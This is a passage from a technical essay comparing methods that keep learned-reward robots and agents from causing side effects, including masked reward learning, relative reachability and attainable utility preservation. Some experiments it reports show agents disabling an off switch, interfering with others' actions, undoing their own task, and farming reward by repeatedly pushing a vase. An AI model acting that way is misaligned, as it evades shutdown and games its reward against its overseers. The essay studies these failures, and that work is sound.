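Under this rule, an existing penalty for hitting traffic cones remains after a remark about speed, whereas masking would push it towards zero. But a vase that started with a weight of zero keeps that weight, so the rule does not add caution where there was none.

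Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues found a similar trade-off in how strictly to treat everything outside the stated reason. One version of their method requires the rest of the reward to be equal for both paths, which they warn may penalize "legitimate differences unrelated to the stated reason". The other only requires the stated reason to outweigh the rest. The strict version did better in most of the cube tests, where size was the only reason anyone gave. In two tasks with varied reasons and misleading background colors, the looser version did better, reaching 79.3% and 90.0% accuracy against 71.3% and 76.0%.

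### Features that matter only sometimes

A single list of relevant features can also be wrong because relevance changes with the situation. *Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that can observe the speed of a vehicle in the next lane. Whether the car should use that speed depends on the presence of a pedestrian crossing. The two vehicles' speeds are generally correlated in both situations, so the correlation alone doesn't show when the car should rely on the other vehicle's speed. The paper therefore scores a predictor by its error in the worst context, so that good performance on ordinary stretches of road can't hide failures at crossings.

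In a kitchen, a robot can pass over a cold stove but should keep its distance from a hot one. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, handle this by adjusting each feature before it enters the reward. Their learner takes the distance to the stove and the rest of the state, and returns an adjusted value. When the stove is off, every distance should give the same value, and as the stove heats up, short distances should give worse values. To learn this, the robot shows a person two situations and asks in which one it better respects a single feature. For distance to a laptop, the pair might be an empty mug and a full mug held dangerously close to it.

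With simulated users, this method needed a tenth as many preference queries as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy, and was up to 15% better with only five to ten queries. It did not always learn correctly when a feature was irrelevant, and some adjusted features still varied when the stove was off or the cup was empty. In a study with 12 people, six shared roughly the same preference about how far a robot should keep a utensil from a person depending on the utensil's sharpness, and the other six described five variations. A language model's guess about what a typical person wants would have missed some of these variations.

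The mug-handover state doesn't include how full the mug is. A mask over this state can mark the laptop as relevant or irrelevant to an instruction, but it can't make the laptop matter only when there is coffee to spill.

### A vase behind the mask

To test the first view, suppose the robot's state includes the position of a vase. The instruction is still "Stay away from the laptop", so the language model gives the vase a 0. During training, the program changes the vase's coordinates at random and penalizes any resulting change in the reward. If training succeeds, a path through the spot where the vase stands gets the same reward as it would with the vase safely on a shelf.

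If two routes keep equally clear of the laptop, the robot can then choose between them only by length. If the reward includes any penalty per step, or the planner breaks ties by length, the robot drives through the vase when that saves a step or two, like the robot heading for the door in the first section. A penalty for hitting the vase would prevent this, but the masking loss trains the reward not to include one.

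The published mask for "Stay away from the laptop" marks the gripper's orientation as irrelevant, so the reward is meant to be the same whether the robot carries the mug level or tips it over.

The workshop paper shows a scene with a vase, a laptop and a person. According to its caption, "stay away from the laptop" states that the laptop is "the only important feature". That is a fair description of what the speaker was talking about but probably not of what the speaker wants, since someone worried about a laptop is unlikely to be happy if the vase is smashed.

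The benchmark can't show whether this causes problems, because its true preferences also give zero weight to any feature that the instruction leaves out. In 80 of the 242 preferences, the simulated person is indifferent to how close the mug gets to the laptop, and in another 81 the person likes it close, so a robot that passes right over the laptop loses points in only the remaining 81. One of the measures on the real robot even counts it as a fault if the reward changes with an irrelevant component. High scores show that Masked IRL recovers narrow preferences well, but a robot could earn those scores while damaging everything that the instruction leaves out.

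Other studies share this limitation. Merker and colleagues added an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker to their table as distractors and gave the distance to each a true weight of zero, so a threat to the bowl can't affect their score. In the mushroom study, participants had to apply reward functions the researchers gave them, so they had no unspoken wishes for the learner to miss.

In one experiment on the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid information about the food from the reward model, even though the true reward depended on it. The robot learned to bring the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food on the way. Its success rate was 4.0%, compared with 97.3% when the reward model had all the relevant information. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time even though it couldn't observe the food either, so the failure came from the learned reward and not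 from the agent's limited view. Food is central to feeding, so leaving it out is a more serious omission than leaving out a vase on a side table, but the result shows that omitting the wrong feature can reduce success more than including a few distractors.

The researchers could easily build a fairer benchmark. They could add a penalty for broken vases to every simulated person's reward function, never mention vases in the instructions, and include the penalty in the final score.

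### Safety as a separate instruction or constraint

Supporters of the first view can reply that the task reward doesn't have to contain everything people care about. The simplest alternative is to state the other requirements in the instruction, which works for the hazards the speaker thinks of. Hwang and colleagues tested the instruction "Stay close to the table surface and away from the human's face", which includes a safety requirement. Masked IRL met both parts and kept the mug upright, while the network without masks often failed to satisfy both.

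According to MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details*, Hwang said that the method can also help when people fail to mention something crucial, such as a laptop near a robot that is fetching a snack. It does this by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path. If a person says "Stay away" and moves the arm around the laptop, the language model can supply the missing word. But the demonstration has to bend around the object, and a vase nowhere near the route doesn't affect it. The language model is also instructed to keep the wording of the original command and return at most two commands, so it has little room to add a warning about vases to a request about laptops.

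Asking the language model a broader question might help more. Merker and colleagues ask it which features a typical person would consider necessary for "safe and successful" completion of the task, and the answer could well include a vase in the robot's way. The protection then depends on the quality of the answer, because the robot never asks the person about a feature that the language model wrongly excluded.

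Engineers can also enforce safety with a hard constraint, a rule that excludes certain paths whatever their reward. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues mention work that limits how far a robot may tilt a cup, and describe such constraints as complementary to their own adjustable features. The reward can then ignore tilting, because the robot uses the reward only to choose among paths that keep the cup level enough. Hard constraints work well for a few serious and familiar hazards. But a limit on tilt doesn't protect the vase, so an engineer needs either a separate constraint for each thing worth protecting or a general rule that covers things nobody has listed.

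## Second view: penalize the loss of reachable states

On the second view, engineers should take whatever reward they have, whether they wrote it by hand or learned it from people, and add a general penalty for making states unreachable. The robot then wouldn't need a list of things worth protecting. The learned reward can keep its weight of zero on the vase, while the separate term penalizes breaking it because nothing the robot does afterwards can make the vase whole again.

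Supporters hope that penalizing the loss of reachable states is easier than learning everything people value. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* argues that it may be hard to guarantee that an agent learns the right goal, but more feasible to keep it able to pursue that goal. If people later turn out to care about vases, the vase is still intact and an engineer can correct the reward.

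Krakovna and colleagues write the combined reward for one step as

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here r is the task reward, s_{t+1} is the state the agent has just reached, and s′_{t+1} is the baseline state to compare it with. The deviation measure d gives the distance between the two, and β scales the penalty for that distance. The penalty discourages deviation without forbidding it, so an agent can still break eggs when an omelette earns enough reward, but the small gain from walking through a vase doesn't outweigh the penalty.

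An engineer chooses the baseline and the deviation measure separately. The simplest choices give the agent reasons to do things nobody wants.

### The baseline

The most obvious baseline is the starting state, s′_t = s₀. It works well when only the agent changes the world. In the sushi world from the first section, the customer's meal is irreversible, so the agent incurs a penalty for it. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt on its way to the goal, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. On AXRP, Krakovna raised a more serious version, in which an agent might take control of its surroundings to stop people from using up options.

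The inaction baseline avoids this. It is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for the meal. This baseline causes a problem when the task is to prevent something. In another test world, a vase travels along the belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Without the agent, the vase would soon be broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent keeps incurring a penalty for it. The agent scores highest by taking the vase off the belt, collecting the points and putting the vase back. This is offsetting, which Leike and colleagues had warned about in 2017.

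The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. It comes from Alexander Turner and colleagues, whose penalty, attainable utility preservation, measures how well the agent could pursue other goals. Once the vase is off the belt, the baseline state has an unbroken vase too, so the agent has no reason to put the vase back. The agent is also penalized for each change only once, in the step when it makes the change.

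But looking back only one step can miss delayed damage. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt. The vase is still whole after that action, and by the time it breaks, skipping the latest action wouldn't have saved it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add inaction rollouts, which simulate doing nothing from the current state and from the baseline, then compare the two futures. The vase breaks only in the future that starts from the current state, so the agent is penalized as soon as it puts the vase on the belt.

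### The deviation measure

Krakovna and colleagues build their measures on reachability. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ_r^N]

where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y under policy π, and γ_r is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ_r = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never get to has a reachability of 0. With γ_r = 1, distance stops mattering, and R is the probability that the agent gets there at all if it follows the best policy.

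The simpler measure, unreachability, is the difficulty of getting from the current state to the baseline:

d_UR(s_t; s′_t) = 1 − R(s_t; s′_t)

Any irreversible action raises this penalty to its maximum of 1, so breaking one vase is penalized as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, compare breaking an egg with setting the kitchen on fire. If the penalty depends only on whether the agent can return to the starting state, it is the same for both, and an agent that has to break an egg anyway gets no additional penalty for the fire.

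The box world from the first section has the same problem, though less obviously. Even if the agent takes the safer route, pushing the box right and later back, it ends up on the other side of the box and can never restore the exact starting state. Both routes therefore incur a penalty of 1, so the agent takes the shorter one, which puts the box in the corner.

Relative reachability looks at every state instead of only the baseline:

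d_RR(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) · Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states. The formula averages, over all states s, how much less reachable s is from the current state than from the baseline, counting gains as zero so that they can't cancel losses. An agent that swaps the sushi on the belt for a vase and then breaks the vase may have as many options as before, so a penalty on the total number of options could miss the damage. In the box world, pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, so that push gets a larger penalty than the push to the right.

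### From one broken vase to ten

Suppose a room contains several vases, the robot can reach every state at the start, and breaking a vase is permanent. With γ_r = 1, only permanent losses count. The first vase is whole in half of all states, and the robot can't reach any of those once it breaks the vase, so d = 0.5. Breaking a second vase puts half of the remaining states out of reach. After k broken vases, d = 1 − 2^(−k).

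Now suppose the shortcut through the first vase saves 2 units of reward, and the robot pays the penalty once, as it does with the stepwise baseline. It walks around the vase when 0.5β is more than 2, which means when β exceeds 4. (With the starting state or the inaction baseline, it would pay again at every step until the end of the run. If it paid three times, a β above 1.33 would be enough.)

The last column below gives the β needed to protect each further vase from a shortcut that saves 2 units.

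| Vases broken | States still reachable | d | Added by the last vase | β must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 8 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 16 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 2,048 |

So each broken vase adds less to the penalty than the one before. A robot that has smashed nine vases incurs almost no further penalty for smashing a tenth, although the owner probably minds the tenth about as much as the first. Relative reachability is more sensitive to magnitude than unreachability, but in a room like this one, the difference matters mostly for the first few vases.

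Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight, since people value some states much more than others. Weights can fix the flattening. With n vases, an engineer could give a weight of 1/n to each of the n states in which exactly one vase is whole and everything else is in some fixed position, and a weight of zero to all other states. Breaking a vase then makes one of the weighted states unreachable, so k broken vases give d = k/n, and the tenth adds as much to d as the first. But to choose these weights, the engineer must already know to count vases, and the general penalty was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

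β is hard to set, even with the same numbers. Suppose a task is worth 5 units, the robot has to break one vase to do it, and breaking a second would save 2 more units. If β is above 10, the robot does nothing, because the penalty for breaking the first vase is greater than the value of the task. If β is below 8, it breaks both. It breaks only the first, as people want, when β is between 8 and 10. If the task were worth less than 4 units, no value of β would work.

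On AXRP, Krakovna said the usual approach is to start with a high β and lower it until the agent starts doing something. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that this can take the agent straight from doing nothing to behaving unsafely. In the example, an engineer who starts with β at 24 and halves it each time finds that the robot stands still at 12 and breaks both vases at 6.

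### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in small grid worlds, with a simple learning agent that trained for 10,000 episodes and stopped exploring for the last 1,000. They averaged each result over 20 random seeds and scaled the scores so that desired behavior scored 1 and undesired behavior scored 0.

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world, 0.98 in the world with the rescued vase and 0 in the box world. So only the box world tests whether a penalty prevents a side effect, while the other two test whether the penalty causes new problems.

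| Measure and baseline | Sushi | Rescued vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Unreachability, inaction | Pass | Fails if discounted | Fail |
| Unreachability, stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Relative reachability, starting state | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction, discounted | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction, undiscounted | Pass | Pass | Pass |
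| Relative reachability, stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Unreachability with the starting state as the baseline passes the sushi test only by accident. The belt moves regardless of what the agent does, so the agent can never restore the starting state, and the penalty stays at 1. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* describes this penalty as equivalent to a movement penalty.

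Undiscounted relative reachability passes the rescued-vase test for a better reason. The agent can undo the rescue, so the rescue incurs no penalty and there is nothing to offset. This works only if the penalty ignores gains in reachability. Krakovna and colleagues also tried a version that penalizes both gains and losses, and with the inaction baseline the agent put the vase back on the belt.

These results depend on generous tuning, because for each penalty and each world, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best average score on a hidden performance function like the one in the first section. The experiments therefore show that a good β exists in these worlds, but not that an engineer without the hidden score could find it. In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues used a more realistic rule, choosing the largest β that still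 let the agent earn the full task reward (or at least 90% of it, for agents that used an approximation).

Krakovna and colleagues also tested the penalties in a world with an off switch, which may end the run before the agent reaches its goal unless the agent disables it. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under relative reachability, probably because an agent that has been switched off can't reach anything, so staying on only adds options, which relative reachability doesn't penalize. The agent left the switch alone under the version that penalizes gains, but that version can also discourage improvements that people want. With the starting-state baseline, the agent left the switch alone under every version. They had no results for the stepwise baseline, because their method for computing rollouts assumes a deterministic world.

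Undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline fails here even though it passed all three tests in the table. This failure is serious because an engineer who looked only at the table would have had no warning of it.

### The open door

In the first round of experiments, the stepwise baseline looked like the best choice. Krakovna and colleagues reversed that advice in the 2020 paper because of an example in which an agent must open the front door of a house to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

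When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts that the vase will break, and the agent is penalized for this whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the default is that the door stays open and the vase breaks, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty and the agent has no reason to close it. The inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with a world in which the agent never left, the door is shut and the vase is whole, so the agent does have a reason to close the door.

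Closing the door is also offsetting, since the agent undoes its own action. It is desirable because the agent opened the door only to get to the store, whereas taking the vase off the belt was the purpose of the task. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both kinds of offsetting, while the inaction baseline can preserve it.

Krakovna and colleagues now recommend the inaction baseline and rely on the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. In the vase example, the agent would receive a reward for every step in which the vase is whole, instead of a single reward for rescuing it. On AXRP, Krakovna admitted that the original reward was poorly designed. In an early version of that world, the agent pushed the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward repeatedly, and she changed the layout to prevent this.

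Lindner and colleagues give three reasons why this division of labor may not work. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects of the finished state. Many tasks have no finished state. And an agent that keeps earning reward after the task is done has a reason to resist shutdown. Krakovna also had doubts about agents that run for a long time, because the world in which the agent never acted drifts further from the real one over time. She thought the best measure would still eventually be based on available options, but was much less sure about the baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, a 2025 paper, still uses the stepwise version because it penalizes each action once and does not penalize inaction.

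The 2020 paper also gives the whole approach a firmer basis. Side effects matter, on this account, because people may want something else done in the same place later. The agent therefore earns extra reward for being able to complete possible future tasks, each of which is to reach some state g. If the agent is n steps from g and the baseline is n′ steps from g, the extra reward for that task is proportional to

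γ^max(n, n′) = min(γ^n, γ^n′)

The agent gains nothing if it could reach g sooner than the baseline, but if it would reach g later, it loses max(γ^n′ − γ^n, 0), which is the term for state g in relative reachability. So the two methods give the agent the same incentives in a deterministic environment.

Krakovna and colleagues could then define interference exactly. The extra term gives the agent an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward set to zero, following the baseline is no longer the best policy from the start. They proved that their method never creates this incentive in a deterministic environment. Randomness makes it harder to avoid. If there is a 10% probability that a person will walk in and knock over a vase, the agent shouldn't stop the person when that would happen, and shouldn't break the vase when it wouldn't. The agent would need to know which case it is in, and Krakovna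 and colleagues can arrange that only in a simulator, by fixing the random seed.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

The inaction baselines all assume that the agent can do nothing, and that the result is a sensible basis for comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the counterexample of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing for a moment causes a crash. The stepwise baseline therefore compares each action with a crash, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too.

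Starting from the beginning of the run doesn't necessarily help because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, the agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving. An engineer can replace the no-op with a safer default, such as following the road, but would then have to design a default for every kind of task. The penalty would lose some of the generality that made it attractive.

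Krakovna and colleagues reply in the 2020 paper that the baseline should represent what happens by default, not what is safe. It is meant to filter out events that the agent didn't cause. That is a fair answer for the sushi, which someone eats by default. It is less convincing for the car, because the agent is responsible for steering, and most people would blame a driver who let go of the wheel.

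Rollouts have a related problem because they simulate what happens if the agent stops acting after its current step. As Lindner and colleagues note, an agent that jumps can't plan its landing in this simulation, so a harmless jump may look like a fall.

In a chaotic environment, even small actions can make the world very different from the baseline. An agent that moves around might eventually change the weather. Lindner and colleagues argue that the agent then either does nothing or has such a low β that it no longer avoids real damage. They expect this problem to get worse as agents become better at predicting the detailed consequences of their actions.

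A coarser description of the world would help, since the exact positions of air molecules don't matter to people. On AXRP, Krakovna said she preferred a description as coarse as possible that still captures every difference people care about. But that brings back the problem of missing features. Relative reachability can protect a vase that has zero weight because nobody tested it, but only if the robot's states distinguish whole vases from broken ones. Otherwise, breaking the vase doesn't affect the penalty. Irrelevant properties such as Jerry Fodor's fridgeons also cause trouble, because adding them to the description changes how many states each action makes unreachable.

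### The cost of computing reachability

Exact relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, so the work of estimating them all naively grows with the square of the number of states, as *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) notes. A room with ten vases and 100 squares the robot can occupy has 102,400 states and about 10 billion pairs, and each additional vase multiplies the number of pairs by four. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a larger test suite for side effects, concluded that relative reachability needed more research before anyone could use it in large, changing environments.

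For the 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate how well the agent could reach any goal from any state, updating it on ten sampled goals at a time. In a puzzle with three boxes, where the exact method ran out of memory, an ordinary agent caused 3 side effects per episode and the agent with the network caused 1.04. With two boxes, the ordinary agent caused 2, the agent with the network caused 0.53, and the agent with the exact method caused none. In the original box world, the agent with the network still trapped the box in about 22% of episodes. The network is an improvement over having no penalty, but it is a weak safeguard against damage that can't be undone.

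A faster option is to measure how far things have moved instead of reachability. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains agents to control chosen variables, such as the position of one object, and penalizes the distance between the starting state and the current state in all the other variables. It scales each variable by its range, so one number sets the strength of the whole penalty. This penalty takes almost no time to compute, but it penalizes moving a vase as much as an equally large irreversible change. It also uses the starting state as its baseline, which gives the agent a reason to prevent or undo changes that other people make.

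Engineers can also train a network to predict whether a change is reversible. One common method trains it to predict whether two successive states are in the right order, on the assumption that reversible changes look natural in both directions. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) describes a case in which this fails. When an object has fallen to the floor beyond the robot's reach and lies still, successive states are identical, so the network can't use their order to distinguish an object at rest from one the robot has lost for good. The paper concludes that a test needs a simulator that checks what the robot can reach.

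Even a simulator may not be enough to determine which states an agent working with software can still reach. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that language-model agents had made in telecom, banking and personal-app tasks, and tried to determine whether each could be fixed. They fixed 57 and proved from the environment's code that 15 couldn't be fixed. They couldn't determine whether the other 57 (44%) were fixable, even though they could restore the exact state after each error. Relative reachability would need answers of this kind about every state, while the agent is working.

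Their results also suggest that reachability can understate damage. The formula for R assumes the best possible policy, so an error counts as reversible if any sequence of actions would undo it. Yet all 12 models that Dokme and colleagues tested failed to fix the same 12 of the 57 errors with a known fix, even with repair guidance. And when the researchers could identify exactly when an error became impossible to fix, it was at the mistaken action itself. This gives some support for penalizing the agent before it acts instead of relying on it to clean up.

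Finally, the formula counts only the agent's options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this objection to the future-task method and to attainable utility preservation, and the objection applies equally to relative reachability. If a robot puts the vase on a shelf that only the robot can reach, it can still take the vase down, so with γ_r = 1 the penalty is zero, even though the owner can no longer get the vase without asking the robot.

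## Second view, continued: preserve the ability to pursue other goals

Relative reachability treats every state as worth keeping reachable. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) instead measures how well the agent could still pursue a set of other goals. The argument for AUP starts from the observation that engineers usually arrive at a good reward function by getting it wrong and then correcting it.

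Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, describe this process as a repeated game. The designer supplies a reward function, sees what goes wrong when the agent acts on it, and supplies a better one, repeatedly. The agent should do well by the correct reward over the whole game, not only in the current round. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, the designer can redirect it with the next reward function, but if it breaks an expensive machine, no later reward function can undo the damage. So the agent should pursue its current reward while keeping the correct one attainable, which Turner and colleagues call conservative agency.

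Nobody knows the correct reward yet, but Turner and colleagues argue that an agent that stays able to pursue an arbitrary collection of goals will often stay able to pursue the correct one, even if the collection doesn't include it. This is because the same accidents interfere with many different goals. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine can't make any of its products.

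### The penalty

The designer gives the agent some auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which can be random. For each one, Q_i(s, a) is the discounted total of R_i that the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then did its best to pursue R_i. This is the goal's attainable utility. The penalty compares each action with the no-op:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)|

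Scale(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s, no-op)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

R is the task reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by the scale expresses the change as a share of what the agent could attain by doing nothing, so multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by ten makes no difference. (This version of the scale needs positive auxiliary rewards.)

Suppose the auxiliary goals are arranging flowers and watching the window. If the robot does nothing, it can attain 10 on the first and 6 on the second. If it breaks the vase, it can attain 4 and 6. The penalty is |4 − 10| + |6 − 6| = 6 and the scale is 16, so with λ = 0.67 the robot loses 0.67 × 6/16, or about 0.25, from its reward for that step.

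In the first section's example, the route through the vase was worth 0.125 more than the route around it. If we ignore deductions for other steps, a deduction of 0.25 at step two, or about 0.20 after discounting, is enough to make the robot go around.

The absolute value signs mean that the penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Gains are included because, as the previous section described, an agent may disable its off switch if the penalty counts only losses. Suppose there is an even chance that someone is about to switch the robot off, so doing nothing leaves attainable utilities of (5, 3), while hiding behind a shelf would leave (10, 6). A penalty on losses alone would be zero, but the penalty on absolute changes is 8. The scale is also 8, so hiding reduces the robot's reward by 0.67. The same rule also penalizes a robot for repairing a machine that nobody told it to repair.

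The strength λ has a natural upper limit in tasks that end when the agent reaches its goal. Once the run is over, the agent can't collect any more auxiliary reward, so every attainable utility drops to zero, the penalty equals the whole scale, and the deduction is exactly λ. If the goal is worth 1, reaching it yields 1 − λ, which is 0.33 when λ is 0.67 but negative when λ is above 1. Doing nothing always yields zero, so an agent with λ above 1 never finishes the task. The limit scales with the reward, so it would be 10 for a goal worth 10. An engineer can start near the limit and lower λ until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues criticized this kind of downward search, but here the engineer at least knows where to start.

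### Results in small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds, each of which tests for one particular mistake that the agent might make, either in pursuing its goal or because of a badly designed penalty. The agent usually got 1 point for reaching a goal, and a hidden score subtracted 2 if it made the mistake. By default, AUP used 30 auxiliary rewards, each of which gave every state a random number between 0 and 1. One version of AUP was model-free, meaning it learned from experience without simulating the future. The full version looked nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world.

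| Mistake to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Model-free AUP | Full AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Bumping into a person | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Disabling the off switch | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

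AUP's advantage over relative reachability in the table mostly supports two design choices, its baseline and its penalty for gains as well as losses. It provides little evidence about whether it is better to preserve goals or states. Turner and colleagues ran relative reachability with the inaction baseline, with discounting, and with a penalty only for losses. When they gave AUP the inaction baseline, it failed the vase test too, and when they made AUP ignore gains, it failed the off-switch test. They expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalized both gains and losses.

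The model-free version fails the off-switch test because it looks only one step ahead. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 point for every step the agent stays on, and the agent has two steps to disable the switch. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now makes 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points attainable. If the agent does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so 249 points remain attainable. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1. The full version simulates doing nothing for several steps, by which time the agent has been switched off, so the penalty is about 250.

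The most surprising result is that the model-free version needed only five random auxiliary rewards to avoid pushing the crate into the corner. Turner and colleagues argue that if attainable utilities were unrelated across goals, you would expect to need an enormous number of random rewards before finding a goal that resembles "don't have side effects".

### Why a random goal can protect a vase

A rough calculation helps explain the result. Suppose a patient agent can stop in any state, and a reward gives each state an independent random number between 0 and 1. The agent does best by going to the reachable state with the highest number and staying there. If the vase is whole in half of all reachable states, there is a 50% chance that the best state is one of them. Breaking the vase therefore lowers the attainable utility for about half of all such rewards. With five random rewards, there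 is only a 1 in 32 chance that none of them is affected.

Like relative reachability, random goals can therefore protect a vase that nobody tested, as long as the agent's states distinguish whole vases from broken ones. They also protect things that people reasonably consider irrelevant, so an agent may take extra steps to preserve a heap of rubbish that it could never put back together.

By the same calculation, the protection seems to weaken as the world grows. The highest of n random numbers between 0 and 1 averages n/(n + 1). When the agent loses half of its n reachable states, the average loss, as a share of the scale, is 1/(n + 2), which is about 8% with 10 states but only 0.1% with 1,000. If λ has to stay below 1, the deduction for breaking the vase in the 1,000-state world is at most about 0.001, which deters the agent only from shortcuts that are very slightly better. Relative reachability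 would still penalize the same loss by 0.5. Discounting changes these figures because nearby states then count for more, but in a large world there is usually another state that is almost as good for a random goal.

Turner and colleagues suggest using more relevant goals in complicated environments. An engineer could train the agent to handle vases, clean and make widgets, then use what it learned to compute the penalty. This would make the penalty much more sensitive to broken vases and dirty floors. The engineer would still have to think of vases, but wouldn't have to list all the ways a robot might damage one.

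### SafeLife

The test suite from *SafeLife 1.0* is much harder. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbors are alive. SafeLife adds an agent that walks around the grid and can create or destroy cells. Cells next to the agent neither appear nor die, so it can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking past. The worlds have billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier experiments.

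In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried AUP on four SafeLife tasks. In three, the agent earned reward for gray cells in marked areas, and in the fourth it earned reward for removing red cells. Green cells did not affect the reward. The side-effect score measured how much the green cells at the end of an episode differed from the pattern that would have developed without the agent.

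Learning attainable utilities for rewards that assign a separate random number to each observation would have taken far too much experience here, so the researchers used a single auxiliary reward built in another way:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps and recorded what it saw.
2. The researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and then reconstructs it, to squeeze every image into one number. That number was the auxiliary reward.
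3. Another network spent a million steps learning how much of this reward the agent could attain after each action.
4. The agent then trained on the task with the AUP penalty for 3.9 million steps on most tasks, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

The table compares this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build gray patterns | Higher | 28% as many |
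| Build gray patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% as many |
| Build gray patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 111% as much | 39% as many |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% as many |

*SafeLife 1.0* had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance on the task. But in two of the four tasks the penalized agent earned more reward, possibly because the penalty also helped it learn. So a penalty needn't make a learning agent worse at its task, though an agent that plans perfectly might still face a trade-off.

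The researchers also tried a simpler penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value. This agent caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent when removing red cells and when building among more green cells, but it earned less reward in every task. In the world with random yellow cells, it usually earned nothing. AUP has an advantage when the agent needs to make reversible changes. If rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, a change that the agent can undo in one step lowers attainable utility by at most 1. An irreversible change can lower it by up to about 33 with the study's discount factor of 0.97. The AUP agent could therefore push crates around with little penalty, while the simpler penalty applied to any crate that was out of its starting place.

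These were good results in 2020, but they don't show that any random goal will work. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with a random weighted sum of pixels, side effects fell by 48% in the world with yellow cells and only slightly in the other tasks. Four or eight auxiliary rewards, which had helped in the small worlds, made the results worse, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why. When λ rose well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving.

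The tests also used the training levels, and side effects tended to increase when the agent trained on more levels. In a separate comparison of settings on the first task, the default version caused just over half of the ordinary agent's side effects, not 28%, so the results depend a good deal on which levels the generator produces.

A single number learned from images presumably reflects whatever varies most on the screen. Green patterns are large enough to affect it, but a small vase might not be. The researchers noted that the auxiliary reward may also miss damage far from the agent. Like the model-free version from 2019, this version compares each action with a single step of doing nothing, so it should have the same trouble with delayed effects.

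### Future tasks

The future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues, which the previous section compared with relative reachability, starts from nearly the same idea as the repeated game. In its simplest form, which has no baseline, the current task ends with probability 1 − γ after each step, and a new one begins in the world as the agent left it. Before the final step of a run, the agent's extra reward is

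r_aux(s) = β(1 − γ) · Σ_g F(g) · V_g(s)

F(g) is the probability that reaching state g is the next task, V_g(s) is γ raised to the number of steps the agent needs to get from s to g, and β sets how much future tasks count. At the final step, the factor 1 − γ becomes 1.

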